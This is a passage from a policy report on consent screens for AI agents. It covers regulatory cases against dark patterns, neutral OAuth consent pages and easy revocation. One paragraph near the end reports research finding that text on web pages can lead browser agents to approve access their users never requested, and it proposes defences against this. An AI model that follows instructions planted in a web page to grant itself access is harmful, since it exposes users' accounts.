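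The FTC has already dealt with a kind of standing grant, in a 2014 case against Apple. It alleged that Apple had not told parents that typing their password to approve a purchase in a child's game also opened a 15-minute window in which the child could buy more without asking. The FTC called this unfair. Apple agreed to refund at least $32.5 million, to obtain informed consent before charging people, and to let them withdraw consent to future charges at any time. An "always allow" button that a user presses to approve one purchase raises much the same question about whether the user was told what else they were approving.

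Legal 500 reports that a US federal appeals court recently lifted an order Amazon had won against Perplexity's shopping agent, Comet. On the evidence before it, the court held that, under the federal computer misuse law, the person who directs the agent is the one who accesses Amazon's systems. If courts treat an agent's acts as its user's own, it matters more whether the user freely chose what to authorise.

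State law can be stricter than the FTC Act. California, for instance, requires refusing to be as easy as accepting, and its privacy agency has enforced this requirement against the carmaker Honda.

### What regulators have won so far

The best-known cases concern subscriptions, game purchases and cookies. The FTC brought the American ones, and France's data protection authority, the CNIL, brought the others.

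| Case | Design at issue | Main proof | Time taken | Sum | Did the interface change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Prime, FTC | Checkout buttons that obscured a subscription, and a long cancellation process | Internal documents and the screens | Four and a half years, from the start of the investigation in March 2021 to the settlement in September 2025 | $2.5 billion, of which $1.5 billion was for refunds | Yes. Amazon simplified cancellation in April 2023 and had to add a clear button to decline Prime |
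| Epic Games, FTC | Confusing buttons that let players buy items with a single press | Over a million complaints, staff warnings and internal tests | About five years from the launch of Fortnite in 2017 to the settlement in December 2022 | $245 million in refunds | Yes. Epic made players hold a button down to buy, and made refunds easier |
| Google cookies, CNIL | One click to accept, several to refuse | Inspection of the websites | Under a year from inspection to fine, in December 2021 | €150 million | Yes. Google began adding a "Reject all" button in April 2022 |
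| Facebook cookies, CNIL | One click to accept, several to refuse | Inspection of the website | Under a year from inspection to fine, in December 2021 | €60 million | Yes. Facebook added a button to decline optional cookies |
| Google accounts and Gmail, CNIL | Sign-up screens that favoured cookies for personalised advertising, and adverts placed among emails | Inspections after a complaint | Three years from the complaint to the fine, in September 2025 | €325 million | The CNIL gave Google six months to comply |

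The FTC's complaint against Amazon described a cancellation process of four pages, six clicks and fifteen options, which Amazon's staff called "Iliad" after Homer's long epic. Internal documents showed that staff had known for years that people were subscribing by accident. The FTC alleged that managers had slowed or rejected improvements because the changes would reduce revenue.

But the ruling that put the most pressure on Amazon rested only on the order of its screens. A week before the settlement, the judge held that Amazon had broken a law on online subscriptions by taking customers' billing details before disclosing the terms. Amazon settled days into the trial, without admitting wrongdoing.

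That subscription law, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, also explains the size of the settlement, because it allows civil penalties for a first violation, which the FTC generally can't obtain under Section 5 alone. In 2021, the Supreme Court also took away the FTC's quickest way of winning refunds in court. A case about an agent's permission screen that involved no subscription would rest mostly on Section 5 and probably bring in far less money.

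In the Epic case, the FTC alleged that Fortnite players could buy an item by accident while waking the game from sleep mode or trying to look at the item more closely. Epic also blocked the accounts of players who disputed charges with their card company. The settlement totaled $520 million, but $275 million of that was a penalty for violating children's privacy. Players received the first refunds in December 2024, two years after the settlement.

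The French cases were quicker because the CNIL didn't need to prove intent, financial loss or an effect on the average visitor. Its inspectors opened the websites and found that refusing cookies took more steps than accepting them. On Facebook, the last button a user had to press to refuse was labelled "Accept Cookies". The CNIL gave both companies three months to fix the problem and threatened them with a further €100,000 for each day of delay after that.

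It also avoided the Irish route, because the French cookie rule comes from an older EU law on electronic communications that lets each national authority act directly. That law covers any access to information stored on a person's device, so it might also apply to an agent that reads files on the user's computer. It exempts access that is strictly necessary for a service the user has asked for, and a vendor would certainly invoke that exemption.

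As of early December 2026, no authority appears to have brought a case over the screen on which a user sets an agent's permissions. The closest is probably the case that Australia's competition regulator brought against Microsoft in October 2025, alleging that the company had told about 2.7 million subscribers to accept its AI assistant Copilot at a higher price or cancel. A cheaper plan without Copilot existed, but subscribers saw it only after they had started to cancel. Microsoft apologised and offered refunds the following month. The hidden, narrower plan resembles the grey link, although subscribers risked paying more, not giving an agent new powers.

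### Would a fine deter an agent vendor?

The fines look small relative to the companies' revenue. Google's €150 million was about six hours of its parent company's revenue in 2021, and Amazon's $2.5 billion was about three weeks of its subscription revenue in 2024. It would be more useful to compare the fines with what the designs earned, but outsiders rarely know that figure.

A rough calculation shows that the fine needed to deter a vendor depends on how often and how quickly regulators catch offenders. Suppose a vendor has 10 million users, a hidden link moves 22% of them into the broad mode, and each of those users brings in an extra €5 a year (an invented figure). The vendor earns €11 million a year from the link. If regulators catch one vendor in ten and take four and a half years, as the FTC did with Amazon, the vendor earns about €50 million in that time. The fine would have to reach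 about €500 million to make the link unprofitable on average. If regulators catch one in two within a year, €22 million is enough.

Raising the maximum to 6% of turnover would therefore help only if regulators imposed larger fines, because a vendor will probably estimate its own fine from past ones. For Amazon, 6% of 2024 worldwide revenue is about $38 billion, about fifteen times what it paid in the Prime case. The GDPR already allows fines of up to 4%, but the CNIL's cookie fines were far below that share of Google's turnover.

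Violations are especially likely to go undetected when they involve agents. Unwanted subscriptions and game purchases appear on a bank statement, and a million people complained to Epic. Somebody who has let an agent read too much mail gets no bill and may never find out. Even users who notice may not complain, since the mild dark patterns in Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiment didn't make people angry. Regulators who wait for complaints will miss most of these cases, and the French method of opening the product and counting the steps seems much better suited to finding them.

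Enforcement changed the interfaces, often before companies paid anything. Amazon shortened its cancellation process during the FTC's investigation, two months before the FTC sued. By January 2022, the CNIL had taken nearly 100 corrective measures over cookies, most of them against companies less well known than Google. Other companies changed less. Singh and colleagues still found manipulative cookie banners throughout their sample in 2026, years after the French fines.

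Google's record suggests a different limit, since each of these fines concerned a different design. The CNIL fined the company in 2020 for setting cookies without consent, in 2021 for making refusal harder than acceptance, and in 2025 over account sign-up and adverts in Gmail. An agent vendor under pressure could likewise put an equal "narrow" button on its set-up screen and then rely on frequent prompts with an "always allow" option. Article 29 of the Digital Fairness Act might cover this if the regulator checks what the agent can do after a month of use as well as the first screen.

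If vendors want broad grants partly for the data, regulators could also order them to delete what they built with it. In 2021 the FTC settled with Everalbum, a photo storage company that had turned on face recognition by default for most users while implying that it would ask them first. Everalbum had to delete the face recognition models it had built with users' photos. A similar order could cost an agent vendor that trains its models on users' requests more than any of the French fines, and the regulator wouldn't need to estimate the monetary value of a permission.

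## Moving the consent page to a neutral host

Fines and deletion orders come years after users have clicked through a vendor's consent screen. A regulator could instead require a neutral hosted consent page, designed and run by a party with nothing to gain from the user's answer rather than by the company that profits from a broad grant. Much of the infrastructure already exists, because an agent that connects to an online account usually sends its user to a page on another organization's website.

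### How an agent gets its key

OAuth is the common standard for these connections. Before it spread, an app that wanted to read someone's mail often asked for the password, which let it do everything the owner could. OAuth replaces the password with a token, a string of characters that works as a limited key. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes the token as expressing the user's consent, its scope and its duration.

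Suppose a user wants a new assistant to summarise their inbox:

1. The vendor has already registered its app with the mail service, so the service can recognise it.
2. The user clicks "Connect mail". The assistant sends their browser to the mail service's website, along with a list of the scopes it wants, such as "read mail" and "send mail".
3. The user signs in there, so the vendor never sees the password.
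4. The mail service shows a consent page that names the app and the scopes, and the user approves or refuses.
5. After an approval, the service sends the browser back to the assistant with a short-lived code. The vendor's server exchanges the code for the token directly, so the token doesn't pass through the browser, where other software might copy it.
6. The assistant presents the token each time it asks for mail, and the service rejects any request outside the approved scopes.

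The last step enforces the limits the user approved. If the token covers only reading, the mail service won't send a message for the agent, even if the agent has misunderstood its user or an attacker has taken control of it. Tokens often expire within hours, but many services also issue a second token that the agent can use to renew the first, so a single approval gives the agent ongoing access.

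### What the vendor still controls

The vendor chooses which scopes to request, and many apps request too much. *OAuthHub* (2026) examined 62 apps from Google's marketplace for workplace software and found that 50 requested more access than they needed. The researchers inferred each app's needs from its description, so they may have missed a few legitimate uses. *Lost in Permissions* (Longo, Verna and colleagues, 2026) found many apps that requested overly broad access among over 8,000 for Microsoft 365. Some, for example, requested permission to read and change an organisation's whole user directory.

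The services share the blame because they write the list of scopes that vendors choose from. Most of the Google apps asked to read and write everything of a certain type when they needed only a small part of it, and finer scopes would have let them ask for less. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) makes the more basic criticism that a scope names a kind of operation, such as sending mail, rather than the user's particular task, such as telling the school that a child will join the trip. The paper proposes permissions tied to the task. Until services adopt something similar, even a neutral page can offer only the choices that the service supports.

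Some engineers want agents to take a larger part in choosing scopes. *OAuth Scope Aggregation* (2026), a draft from the IETF, an internet standards body, proposes that the agent work out the smallest set of scopes for a multi-step job and request them together, to reduce repeated consent requests. This would help with approval fatigue, but the vendor's own software would decide what counts as the smallest set, and the user would be asked to approve the scopes as a bundle.

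The vendor also designs the screen that comes before the consent page and chooses when to show it. A user who has just read "One last step to finish your set-up" may have decided to agree before reaching the mail service. The vendor also decides whether the assistant still works if the user refuses.

OAuth doesn't cover the permission mode. The user decides on the mail service's page whether the agent can send mail, but a setting in the vendor's product controls whether the agent asks before each message. Moving the consent page would therefore leave a preselected broad mode in place. To change that, the mail service would have to hold each outgoing message until the user confirmed it. The IETF's *Authorization use cases* (2026), another draft, provides a basis for this by separating the authority a user grants at the start from a verifiable record of their consent to one critical action.

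### Who could run the page

The service that holds the account is the obvious host, because it already runs the consent page and can enforce the user's choice. It gains little when another company's agent gets broad access, and its customers may blame it for a leak. But Google and Microsoft hold much of the world's mail and also sell agents, so they may not be neutral hosts.

An independent company would not necessarily be a more neutral host. Outside suppliers made the cookie banners that Nouwens and colleagues examined, and few of the banners met the legal conditions. The suppliers' customers were websites that wanted users to consent. An independent host would need income that doesn't depend on vendors, such as a flat fee that a regulator sets.

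| Host | Incentive | Technical reach | Cost | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account-holding service | Gains little from a rival's broad grant, but may sell its own agent | Its own accounts, where it can enforce the limits | Low, because the page exists | Good. No new company handles the login |
| Browser or operating system | The same conflict if its maker sells an agent | Agents on the user's device, but not connections between two companies' servers | Moderate. A few large companies would do the work | Good, if the agent can't operate the prompt itself |
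| Independent company | Depends on who pays it | Any service that agrees to accept its answers | Fairly high. Every service has to connect to it | Adds a new target for attackers |
| Public body | No sales to win, but open to political pressure | Any service that the law compels to take part | High, with constant updates as services change | A single target, and a central list of what each citizen has connected |

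The most practical arrangement is probably for a public body to write the consent page's wording and layout, and for the service that holds the account to host it. For agents on the user's device, the operating system would host the page. Some hosts would still sell agents, so they would not be fully neutral. But they would have little freedom to favour one answer, and users would not have to trust a new company with their login.

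### What the page should show

Take an assistant that wants access to mail and to a shopping account. A workable page would follow these rules:

- **Standard wording.** Every vendor uses the same approved sentence for the same scope. It can add one sentence about why it wants access, marked as its own.
- **No preselection.** Reading mail, sending mail and buying goods are separate choices. The user can approve one and refuse the others, and the assistant receives a token for only that one.
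- **Equal buttons.** "Allow" and "Don't allow" have the same size, colour and number of clicks, and the order is the same for every vendor.
- **Consequences.** "This assistant can send email to anyone in your name, and you can't take a message back" replaces a technical label such as "mail.send".
- **Limits.** The user enters a maximum price per purchase, a monthly total and an end date. If they leave the end date blank, the permission ends with the task.
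- **A record.** The user receives a copy of the wording they saw, their answers, the date and the limits.

Google has adopted part of this already. It announced in 2018 that users would be able to approve an app's requests one by one.

The limits on the consent page are harder to build than its buttons. A mail service can't enforce a spending cap, so the shop or the payment company would have to do it, perhaps with a virtual card like the one Muse uses. Limits on tasks are even harder to build. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes limits on an agent's tasks from limits on the resources it can reach. A mail service can keep an agent out of the calendar, but it can't easily check that the agent reads the inbox only to look for school messages. The page should therefore show which limits the service enforces and which the vendor only promises to follow.

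Consent can also affect people who never see the page. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) gives the example of a chief financial officer whose agent answers questions in a company chat channel. The agent has the officer's access to salary data, so it may reveal salaries to colleagues who have no right to see them. A line such as "People in your shared channels may see what this assistant finds" would have been useful to Shane Mac, whose agent posted his bank balance at work.

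The record matters most when something goes wrong. The IETF's July draft, *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (2026), includes evidence of the user's consent in its plan for agents. Matt Robb would have learned little from a list of scopes alone, but a copy of the wording would have shown whether anyone had warned him that "always allow" covered his home address.

All this could make the page too long to read. The body that writes it should test versions on ordinary users and ask them afterwards what the agent can now do, since the share who click "Allow" doesn't measure how many understood.

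### Apple's tracking prompt

Apple has run the largest experiment with a consent screen that the company seeking consent doesn't control. Since April 2021, iPhone and iPad apps that want to track users across other companies' apps for advertising have had to ask through a pop-up that Apple largely designs. If the user agrees, Apple gives the app an identifier that lets companies recognise the device. Apple therefore controls both the request and the access, like the mail service in OAuth.

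Many people refused. PPC Land (2026), an advertising news site, reports that 11 to 15% agreed soon after the launch and cites an industry average of 38% for the first quarter of 2026. The two figures come from different sources, so differences in counting may explain part of the rise. They also do not show what a neutral screen would achieve, because regulators found that Apple's screen was not neutral.

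France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, fined Apple €150 million in March 2025 over its App Tracking Transparency prompt. In *practices implemented in the sector for mobile application advertising on iOS devices* (2025), it accepted that Apple could protect privacy beyond what the law requires. But consent through Apple's prompt wasn't valid under data protection law, so apps had to show a second screen, and users could refuse once but had to consent twice. The CNIL advised that a small change would make Apple's prompt legally sufficient by itself. Apple appealed, and according to *Apple fined €150M over App Tracking Transparency*, the Paris Court of Appeal had not yet decided the merits in April 2026.

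The Italian Competition Authority (2025) also fined Apple €98.6 million that December. It held that Apple could have protected users equally well by letting developers get consent in a single step.

The German authority, the Bundeskartellamt, compared the prompt with the one Apple used for its own personalised advertising. In its preliminary view, Apple steered users towards refusing other companies and accepting Apple. The prompt for other companies showed a warning hand and used the word "tracking", while Apple's own used the phrase "personalised advertising". Pixel Envy's *After Regulator’s Investigation, Apple Will Make Changes to App Tracking Transparency Prompts* points out that "Ask App Not to Track" was the top button in the prompt for other companies, while the option to turn off personalised adverts was at the bottom of Apple's. Other companies' apps could need up to four consent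 dialogues in a row, while Apple's needed two at most, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Additional Data Protection Rules for Thee But Not for Me*.

Apple rejected this assessment but promised changes, which the Bundeskartellamt made binding in August 2026 without a fine or a finding of infringement. Apple will remove the hand and the word "tracking", and give the two prompts similar wording and button order. App publishers can combine Apple's question with their own and use up to 4,000 characters to explain why they want the data. An independent trustee will monitor Apple for seven years. Warsaw Business Journal's *UOKiK intervenes in Apple’s App Tracking Transparency policy* (2026) reports that Poland's competition authority accepted similar commitments in October, including a liaison officer for publishers' complaints. According to Outlook Business, Apple has said the changes will apply in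 almost all EU countries.

Users may not be better off. In *Kartellamt verpflichtet Apple zu manipulativem Design*, a commentary for the German digital rights site netzpolitik.org, Reuter (2026) argues that Apple had warned people well and that the authority has now weakened their protection. Apple says it still believes the old prompt was clear and effective (Cyprus Mail, 2026). The French case partly supports these critics, because the CNIL listed the mention of tracking among the protections that its small change would preserve. The Bundeskartellamt had the word "tracking" removed because publishers found it alarming.

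The two authorities had different jobs. A competition authority checks whether the host treats its rivals fairly, and a data protection authority checks whether users understand what they are agreeing to. For agents, the data protection authority should write the wording, since a true and relevant warning is not a dark pattern. The competition authority should check that the host's own agent carries the same warning. Letting the vendor put 4,000 characters of persuasive text on the page would be a mistake.

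### Choice screens and open banking

A host that doesn't want a choice page may fail to show it, as happened with Microsoft's browser choice screen. Under a settlement with the European Commission, Microsoft began in March 2010 to offer Windows users in Europe a list of rival browsers in random order. By that November, people had downloaded 84 million browsers through the screen. A later update to Windows 7 left it out, and more than 15 million users did not see it between May 2011 and July 2012. The Commission, which had relied on Microsoft's own reports to check compliance, fined the company €561 million in 2013.

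When Google began offering Android users in Europe a choice of search engine in 2020, it auctioned the places on the list. The auction favoured search engines that made the most money from each user, and Google dropped it the following year after complaints. The host of an agent's consent page shouldn't be able to sell a better position or gentler wording either.

Since March 2024, the Digital Markets Act has required browser choice screens on iPhones and Android phones. The Commission investigated Apple's first version, which users saw only when they opened Safari, and closed the case in 2025 after Apple redesigned the screen. Mozilla reported that daily Firefox users on iPhones in Germany and France roughly doubled, though from a low base. Choosing between products is easier than choosing a scope, because most people have heard of a few browsers.

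Open banking is closer to what an agent needs. In Britain and the EU, a customer can let a budgeting app read their bank account without giving it their password. They agree in the budgeting app, prove who they are on the bank's own website or app, and then return. More than 10 million people and small businesses in Britain were using such services by 2024, so requiring a visit to another company's page need not prevent wide use.

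Banks compete with some of these apps and have reasons to make the visit unpleasant. European rules therefore forbid them to create obstacles, such as asking customers to confirm their consent again. This prevents double requests like those around Apple's prompt, but the app still makes the actual request for consent. For agents, the host's page would instead need to be the only place where the user consents.

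Time limits have also caused problems. Until 2022, British customers had to identify themselves at their bank every 90 days or the app lost access, and many dropped out without meaning to. The Financial Conduct Authority then let the companies behind the apps confirm consent themselves, even though they have an interest in the answer. Australia began its data-sharing scheme with strict consent rules, but in 2024 it allowed companies to combine several consents and preselect the data that a service reasonably needs. For agents, the length of a permission should depend on the risk. Permission to read a calendar could last a year, while permission to spend money could last a month.

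### Privacy signals from the browser

A person could also answer once, in the browser, and have every website respect the answer. The European Commission proposed this for cookies in November 2025, in Article 88b of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data law. Websites would have had to obey machine-readable consent signals. An equivalent for agents would be a setting such as "never give any agent a standing permission to spend my money", which every consent page would read before showing its options.

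The proposal is at risk because the Council deleted the article in June 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix*). The Council's negotiating position of 21 October still leaves the article out, but would make websites wait four months after a refusal before asking again. Parliament hasn't adopted a position, and negotiations can't begin until it does (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*).

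Google, which makes the Chrome browser and earns most of its money from advertising, asked for the deletion. Heer (2026), in *E.U. Privacy Organizations Launch Initiative to Kill Cookie Consent Banners*, quotes Google calling the idea "a proven-failed architecture". Dachwitz (2026), in *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten*, describes intensive lobbying before the Council changed course. In *Open Letter* (2026), published by the Austrian privacy group noyb, a coalition of 19 organisations, companies and academics has asked for the article to be restored.

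Google is right that an earlier signal, Do Not Track, failed. Websites were free to ignore it, and nearly all did. California makes companies honour a newer signal called Global Privacy Control, and in 2022 the cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case brought partly over its failure to honour that signal. From January 2027 the state will also require browsers to offer such a signal. Do Not Track therefore seems to have failed because the law didn't require websites to honour it, not because of a flaw in the technology.

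### Where the remedy could fail

A host with its own agent has a reason to frighten people away from rival agents, as Apple's two prompts illustrate. Its own agent may also skip the consent page, because it already has access to the account. The law could require the host to use the same page for its own agent, with the same scopes and wording. An inspector could check compliance by connecting the host's agent and a rival's and comparing the screens. A trustee like the one in Germany would give rival vendors somewhere to complain. Microsoft's missing choice screen is a good reason not to rely on the host's own reports.

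Persuasion before users reach the consent page is harder to prevent. Some app publishers responded to the limited space in Apple's prompt by showing their own screen first, and agent vendors would surely do the same. A regulator could forbid earlier screens that imitate the official page, misstate the scopes or promise a reward for accepting, but it couldn't realistically police everything an agent says in conversation.

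Sending the consent request to another device would weaken the vendor's influence. *AI Identity* (2026) describes an existing standard, CIBA, under which the agent contacts the company that manages the user's login, and that company sends a consent prompt to the user's registered phone. The user decides outside the vendor's product and doesn't have to be present when the agent starts the job. But the vendor still chooses when to ask, so the login company would have to limit how often an agent can send requests.

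Some agents never need a consent page because they work in the user's own browser, where the user is already signed in to websites. Stytch, a company that sells login software, compares these agents on its blog with agents that have their own OAuth tokens. An agent with its own token has limited permissions that the user can withdraw separately, whereas one that uses the user's session has all the user's powers, needs no extra consent, and keeps its access until the user ends the whole session or turns the feature off. If regulators imposed strict rules only on OAuth pages, vendors would have a new reason to build agents that use the user's session.

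A browser agent may even reach the consent page and answer it. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) found that text on a web page can lead browser agents to approve access that their users' tasks never mentioned. The host can defend against this by requiring something the agent can't supply, such as a fingerprint or an approval on a separate phone. For agents that borrow a session, the browser or operating system would have to act as host and ask the user before the agent enters a mail or bank account. Websites could help by giving agents a separate, narrower way to sign in, but only if agents identify themselves.

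The last problem is that some people approve without reading. A neutral page removes the pressure from a hidden link or a preselected box, but it can't make anyone pay attention. Nearly everyone in Graßl's first group agreed whatever the design, and users with the same habit would probably click through a neutral page too. If every small request led to the neutral page, people would soon dismiss it as they dismiss cookie banners. The host should therefore reserve it for new accounts, new powers and higher spending limits.

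Suppose unfair consent pages would push 22,000 of every 100,000 users into a broad grant, as in the earlier forecast for permission modes. Suppose also that 60% of those 22,000 connect through a neutral page instead, and that persuasion before they reach it still leads half of them to make the broad grant. The 60% and the half are invented figures, but they give a rough estimate of 6,600 unwanted grants prevented. The neutral page would not affect the 50,000 people who would choose the broad grant on a fair screen, even if they gave it little thought.

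## Making refusal and revocation as easy as acceptance

People who approve without reading often learn what they agreed to only when the agent does something they didn't expect. By then, weeks have passed since they saw the consent page, and they need an easy way to take the permission back. Symmetry is the rule that refusing or revoking must be as easy and as visible as accepting. "As easy" is too vague to enforce, so a regulator has to define it by things an inspector can count.

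### Measuring symmetry

An inspector can check the number of steps, the control's location, prominence and wording, how long it takes to work, and how often the vendor asks again. Comparing refusal with acceptance is simple because both buttons are usually on the same screen. Revocation comes later and begins somewhere else, so the inspector needs a fixed starting point, such as the screen that appears when the user opens the product.

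Suppose a mail assistant asks whether it may reply to a school, and the user clicks "Always allow". A month later, the user wants to approve each message again. Revoking the permission takes seven clicks across three menus, compared with the one click it took to grant it. The user opens the account menu and chooses "Settings", then chooses "Apps and data" and "Mail" in the settings menu. In the mail menu, they open "Advanced preferences", switch off "Seamless sending" and confirm in a pop-up that warns that the assistant will become less helpful.

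| Measure | Granting | Revoking, original design | Revoking, redesigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | One click | Seven clicks | One click from any message the assistant has sent, or two from the opening screen |
| Place | In the conversation | Three menus deep | In the conversation, and in a list of permissions linked from the opening screen |
| Prominence | Large coloured button | Small grey switch | Button of the same size and contrast as "Always allow" |
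| Wording | "Always allow" | "Seamless sending" | "Stop always allowing" |
| Waiting time | None | Up to a day | None |
| Frequency of asking | A prompt before every message until the user agrees | A request every three days to switch it back on | No such request for four months |

The redesign drops the pop-up, which slowed down only the people who were leaving. An "Undo" link that stays on screen for a few seconds protects anyone who clicked by accident, without delaying anyone else. The four-month wait matches the one EU governments want for cookie banners.

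Starting from the opening screen, revoking a permission still takes one more click than granting it did. The software that Singh and colleagues built would flag this, as it does any site where withdrawing consent takes more interactions than agreeing. For agents, it seems reasonable to allow one extra click, since an opening screen with a revoke button for every permission would be unusable.

Clicks are also an incomplete measure of effort. One click followed by a password reset can take longer than seven quick clicks, and a short path doesn't help people who can't find it. The inspector should ask ordinary users to revoke a permission, then record how long they take and how many succeed.

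### The European and Californian rules

Article 7(3) of the GDPR already gives people in the EU the right to withdraw consent to the use of their data at any time, and requires that withdrawing be as easy as consenting. *Johnny Can't Revoke Consent Either* (Kancherla, Santos and colleagues, 2024) turns this and related provisions into six duties that researchers can test. A website must offer a way to withdraw, place it in the same interface as the original request, and require no more effort than accepting did. After a withdrawal, it must stop using the data and delete whatever it held only on the basis of consent, record the new choice correctly, and tell the other companies that received the data.

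Regulators disagree about where people should be able to withdraw consent. The Dutch data protection authority recommends only that they can do so somewhere on the same website, while its German counterparts hold that nobody should have to search a privacy policy for the option. The board that represents all the EU authorities recommends a permanent icon or a link in a standard place, but doesn't insist on either. The icon may be better. Kancherla and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who saw one were more likely to recognise the correct way to withdraw than people who saw a link at the foot of the page.

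The "same interface" duty is harder to apply to agents because the user may have granted access on the mail service's page and changed the permission mode in the vendor's app. The safest reading is that the user should be able to stop the agent from either place. Article 7(3) also applies only to consent, so a vendor can avoid it by relying on its contract with the user instead.

California's rule covers both the first refusal and a later change of mind. Under section 7004 of its privacy regulations, the path to a more private option can't be longer, harder or more time-consuming than the path to a less private one. A choice between "Accept All" and "More Information" breaks the rule, but replacing "More Information" with "Decline All" would satisfy it. In a 2024 enforcement advisory, the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) told businesses to check whether their path to "no" is longer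 than their path to "yes". Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, points out that the advisory adds no new duties.

CPPA's *Order of Decision* (2025) against Honda treated a difference of one click as a breach. Advertising cookies on the carmaker's websites were on by default. Turning them off took two clicks, one on a switch and one on "Confirm My Choices", but turning them back on took only one, on "Allow All". By that standard, a design that required seven clicks against one would presumably be a breach too.

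Honda paid $632,500, mostly for conduct unrelated to cookies. The order attributes $382,500, or $2,500 a case, to 153 cases in which Honda demanded too much information, refused requests because it wanted proof of identity, or made people confirm that they had authorised someone else to act for them. The other $250,000 covered the remaining violations, including those involving the cookie tool and missing contracts with advertising companies.

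The order's other terms may be a more useful model than the fine. Honda had 180 days to add a "Reject All" button. It also had to get a user-experience designer to test its privacy request forms on users, and it must publish yearly figures on those requests for five years. Honda admitted no liability.

### The American cancellation rule

In October 2024 the US FTC voted three to two to require sellers to make cancelling a subscription at least as easy as signing up. The rule covered any deal in which the seller treats a customer's silence as permission to keep charging. On 8 July 2025, six days before companies had to comply, a federal appeals court struck it down. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining negative option billing*, notes that the court objected only to the procedure. The FTC had skipped a preliminary analysis that it must carry out when a rule's economic impact exceeds $100 million.

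The FTC restarted its rulemaking on 11 March 2026 by asking the public whether and how to change its older, narrower rule, according to Gibson Dunn's *FTC Restarts Negative Option Rulemaking After Eighth Circuit Vacatur* (2026). Comments closed in April, and as of early December the FTC doesn't appear to have proposed a new text. The law firm BCLP says the process will take years.

In the meantime, the FTC can use the subscription law from the Amazon case, which requires a simple way to stop recurring charges but doesn't require stopping them to be as easy as signing up. Cities and states are also making their own rules. New York City's rule that cancelling must be as easy as signing up took effect on 1 October 2026 (Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett, 2026, *NYC's click-to-cancel rule takes effect Oct. 1*).

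These rules help a person stop paying for an agent, but not withdraw its permission to send mail. A standing grant continues until the user revokes it, much like a subscription, so a legislator could borrow the FTC's wording almost unchanged.

### When the button changes nothing

Making consent as easy to withdraw as to give doesn't help users if the company ignores the withdrawal. Between March and June 2024, Kancherla and colleagues visited popular websites from inside the EU, accepted all cookies, withdrew their consent and checked which cookies remained. Of the 120 sites that let visitors withdraw in the same interface, 69 (57.5%) still had advertising or analytics cookies in the browser. On most sites, withdrawing didn't change the number of these cookies.

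The researchers then tracked the consent record, which many sites keep in a common format so that advertisers can read it. Of the 136 sites they found that used this format and allowed withdrawal, 17 still recorded consent after the researchers withdrew it. One site's record initially showed refusal and changed to consent upon withdrawal.

On 101 of the 136 sites, at least one outside company received the "yes" but not the later "no". On 45 of those, none of the companies observed receiving the "yes" received the "no". Some companies may have learned of the withdrawal through channels the researchers couldn't observe, and a leftover cookie doesn't prove that anyone used it. Those possibilities are less likely to explain why, on 68 of the sites, companies that had apparently not received the "no" went on setting cookies.

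Singh and colleagues found similar problems in 2025. Of the 838 banners they identified on EU sites, 358 offered no way to withdraw consent. Their software rated withdrawal as hard on 275 of the other 480, although a banner could get that rating just for not mentioning the right to withdraw on its first page. With 23% of the 838, refusing didn't stop the cookies.

In *One String to Rule Them All*, Aziz and Wilson (2026) visited 7,896 websites from California in late 2025 to test their opt-outs. They measured tracking pixels, invisible images that report the visit to another company. Among sites that used the advertising industry's consent formats and had loaded these pixels before the opt-out, only 5 to 7% stopped loading them afterwards, depending on the method. Between 29 and 38% loaded as many or more. The test involved refusing tracking that was on by default rather than withdrawing consent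 already given, and Californian law lets some contractors keep receiving data. But 82.7% of the advertisers never received a consent record in either industry format, so most had probably not learned of anyone's choice.

*Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026) blames a basic design flaw in online advertising. When a visitor opts out, websites still send the visitor's data, attach a note about the opt-out, and trust the recipient to discard the data. An agent that connects through OAuth is easier to cut off, because the service that holds the account can reject its token whatever the vendor does. The cookie figures therefore probably overstate the risk that a disconnected agent will keep reading a mailbox, but they are a better guide to what may happen to mail the vendor has already copied.

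### What revocation has to do

Effective revocation takes five steps for an agent. OAuth services can already handle the first, but a regulator would probably have to write requirements for most of the rest.

The service that holds the account starts by cancelling the agent's tokens. According to *User Consent Best Practices in the Age of AI Agents*, Trojanowski's blog post for the login software company Curity, revoking consent stops the agent from renewing its access and should ideally also cancel its current token. Cancelling the current token is harder because many services accept a signed token without checking whether anyone has cancelled it. If that token lasts an hour, the agent could keep sending mail for most of an hour after the user clicks "Stop". The service can shorten this delay by issuing tokens that last five minutes, or eliminate it for risky actions by checking a list of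 cancelled tokens before carrying them out.

Next, the vendor has to stop the tasks that are already running. Without a token the agent can't make new requests to the mail service, but it may have scheduled a message there or left a purchase half finished elsewhere. The vendor's software should check the permission immediately before every action, not just when a task begins. Otherwise an old session can keep a permission that new ones have lost, as happened in Claude Cowork. The user also needs to know where the work stopped, for example that the agent has booked the flight but not the hotel.

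The revocation then has to reach every other agent and service that received access. An agent may split a job among several sub-agents, each with its own token, and the account service can cancel them all only if it has recorded which tokens came from which grant. A sub-agent from another company must be notified of the revocation and should acknowledge it. Until it does, the user's screen should show that access as "not yet confirmed". Agents may also share connections. Shane Mac's agents all did, so removing his bank from one agent's settings might have left the others with access to it. A revocation screen should list every agent that uses the connection.

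The hardest part of revocation is dealing with the data the vendor already holds. By the time a user revokes access to a mailbox, the vendor may have copies of messages, a search index, activity logs and the agent's own notes. If consent was the only legal ground for holding them, the GDPR requires the vendor to delete them, even if the user doesn't ask. But the vendor can't tell from a note such as "daughter's school trip on 12 May" which email it came from, so it can find and delete such notes only if it has labelled each one with the permission that produced it. The vendor may need to keep some records, such as receipts and proof of the original consent. If it has trained a model on the messages, deleting the originals won't remove what the model learned, and the vendor should tell the user this.

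Finally, the vendor sends a confirmation. It should list what access ended and when, which tasks stopped, any agents that haven't responded, what data the vendor deleted, and what data it kept and why. The vendor should confirm that access has ended within seconds, but can report on deletion later.

### Where symmetry falls short

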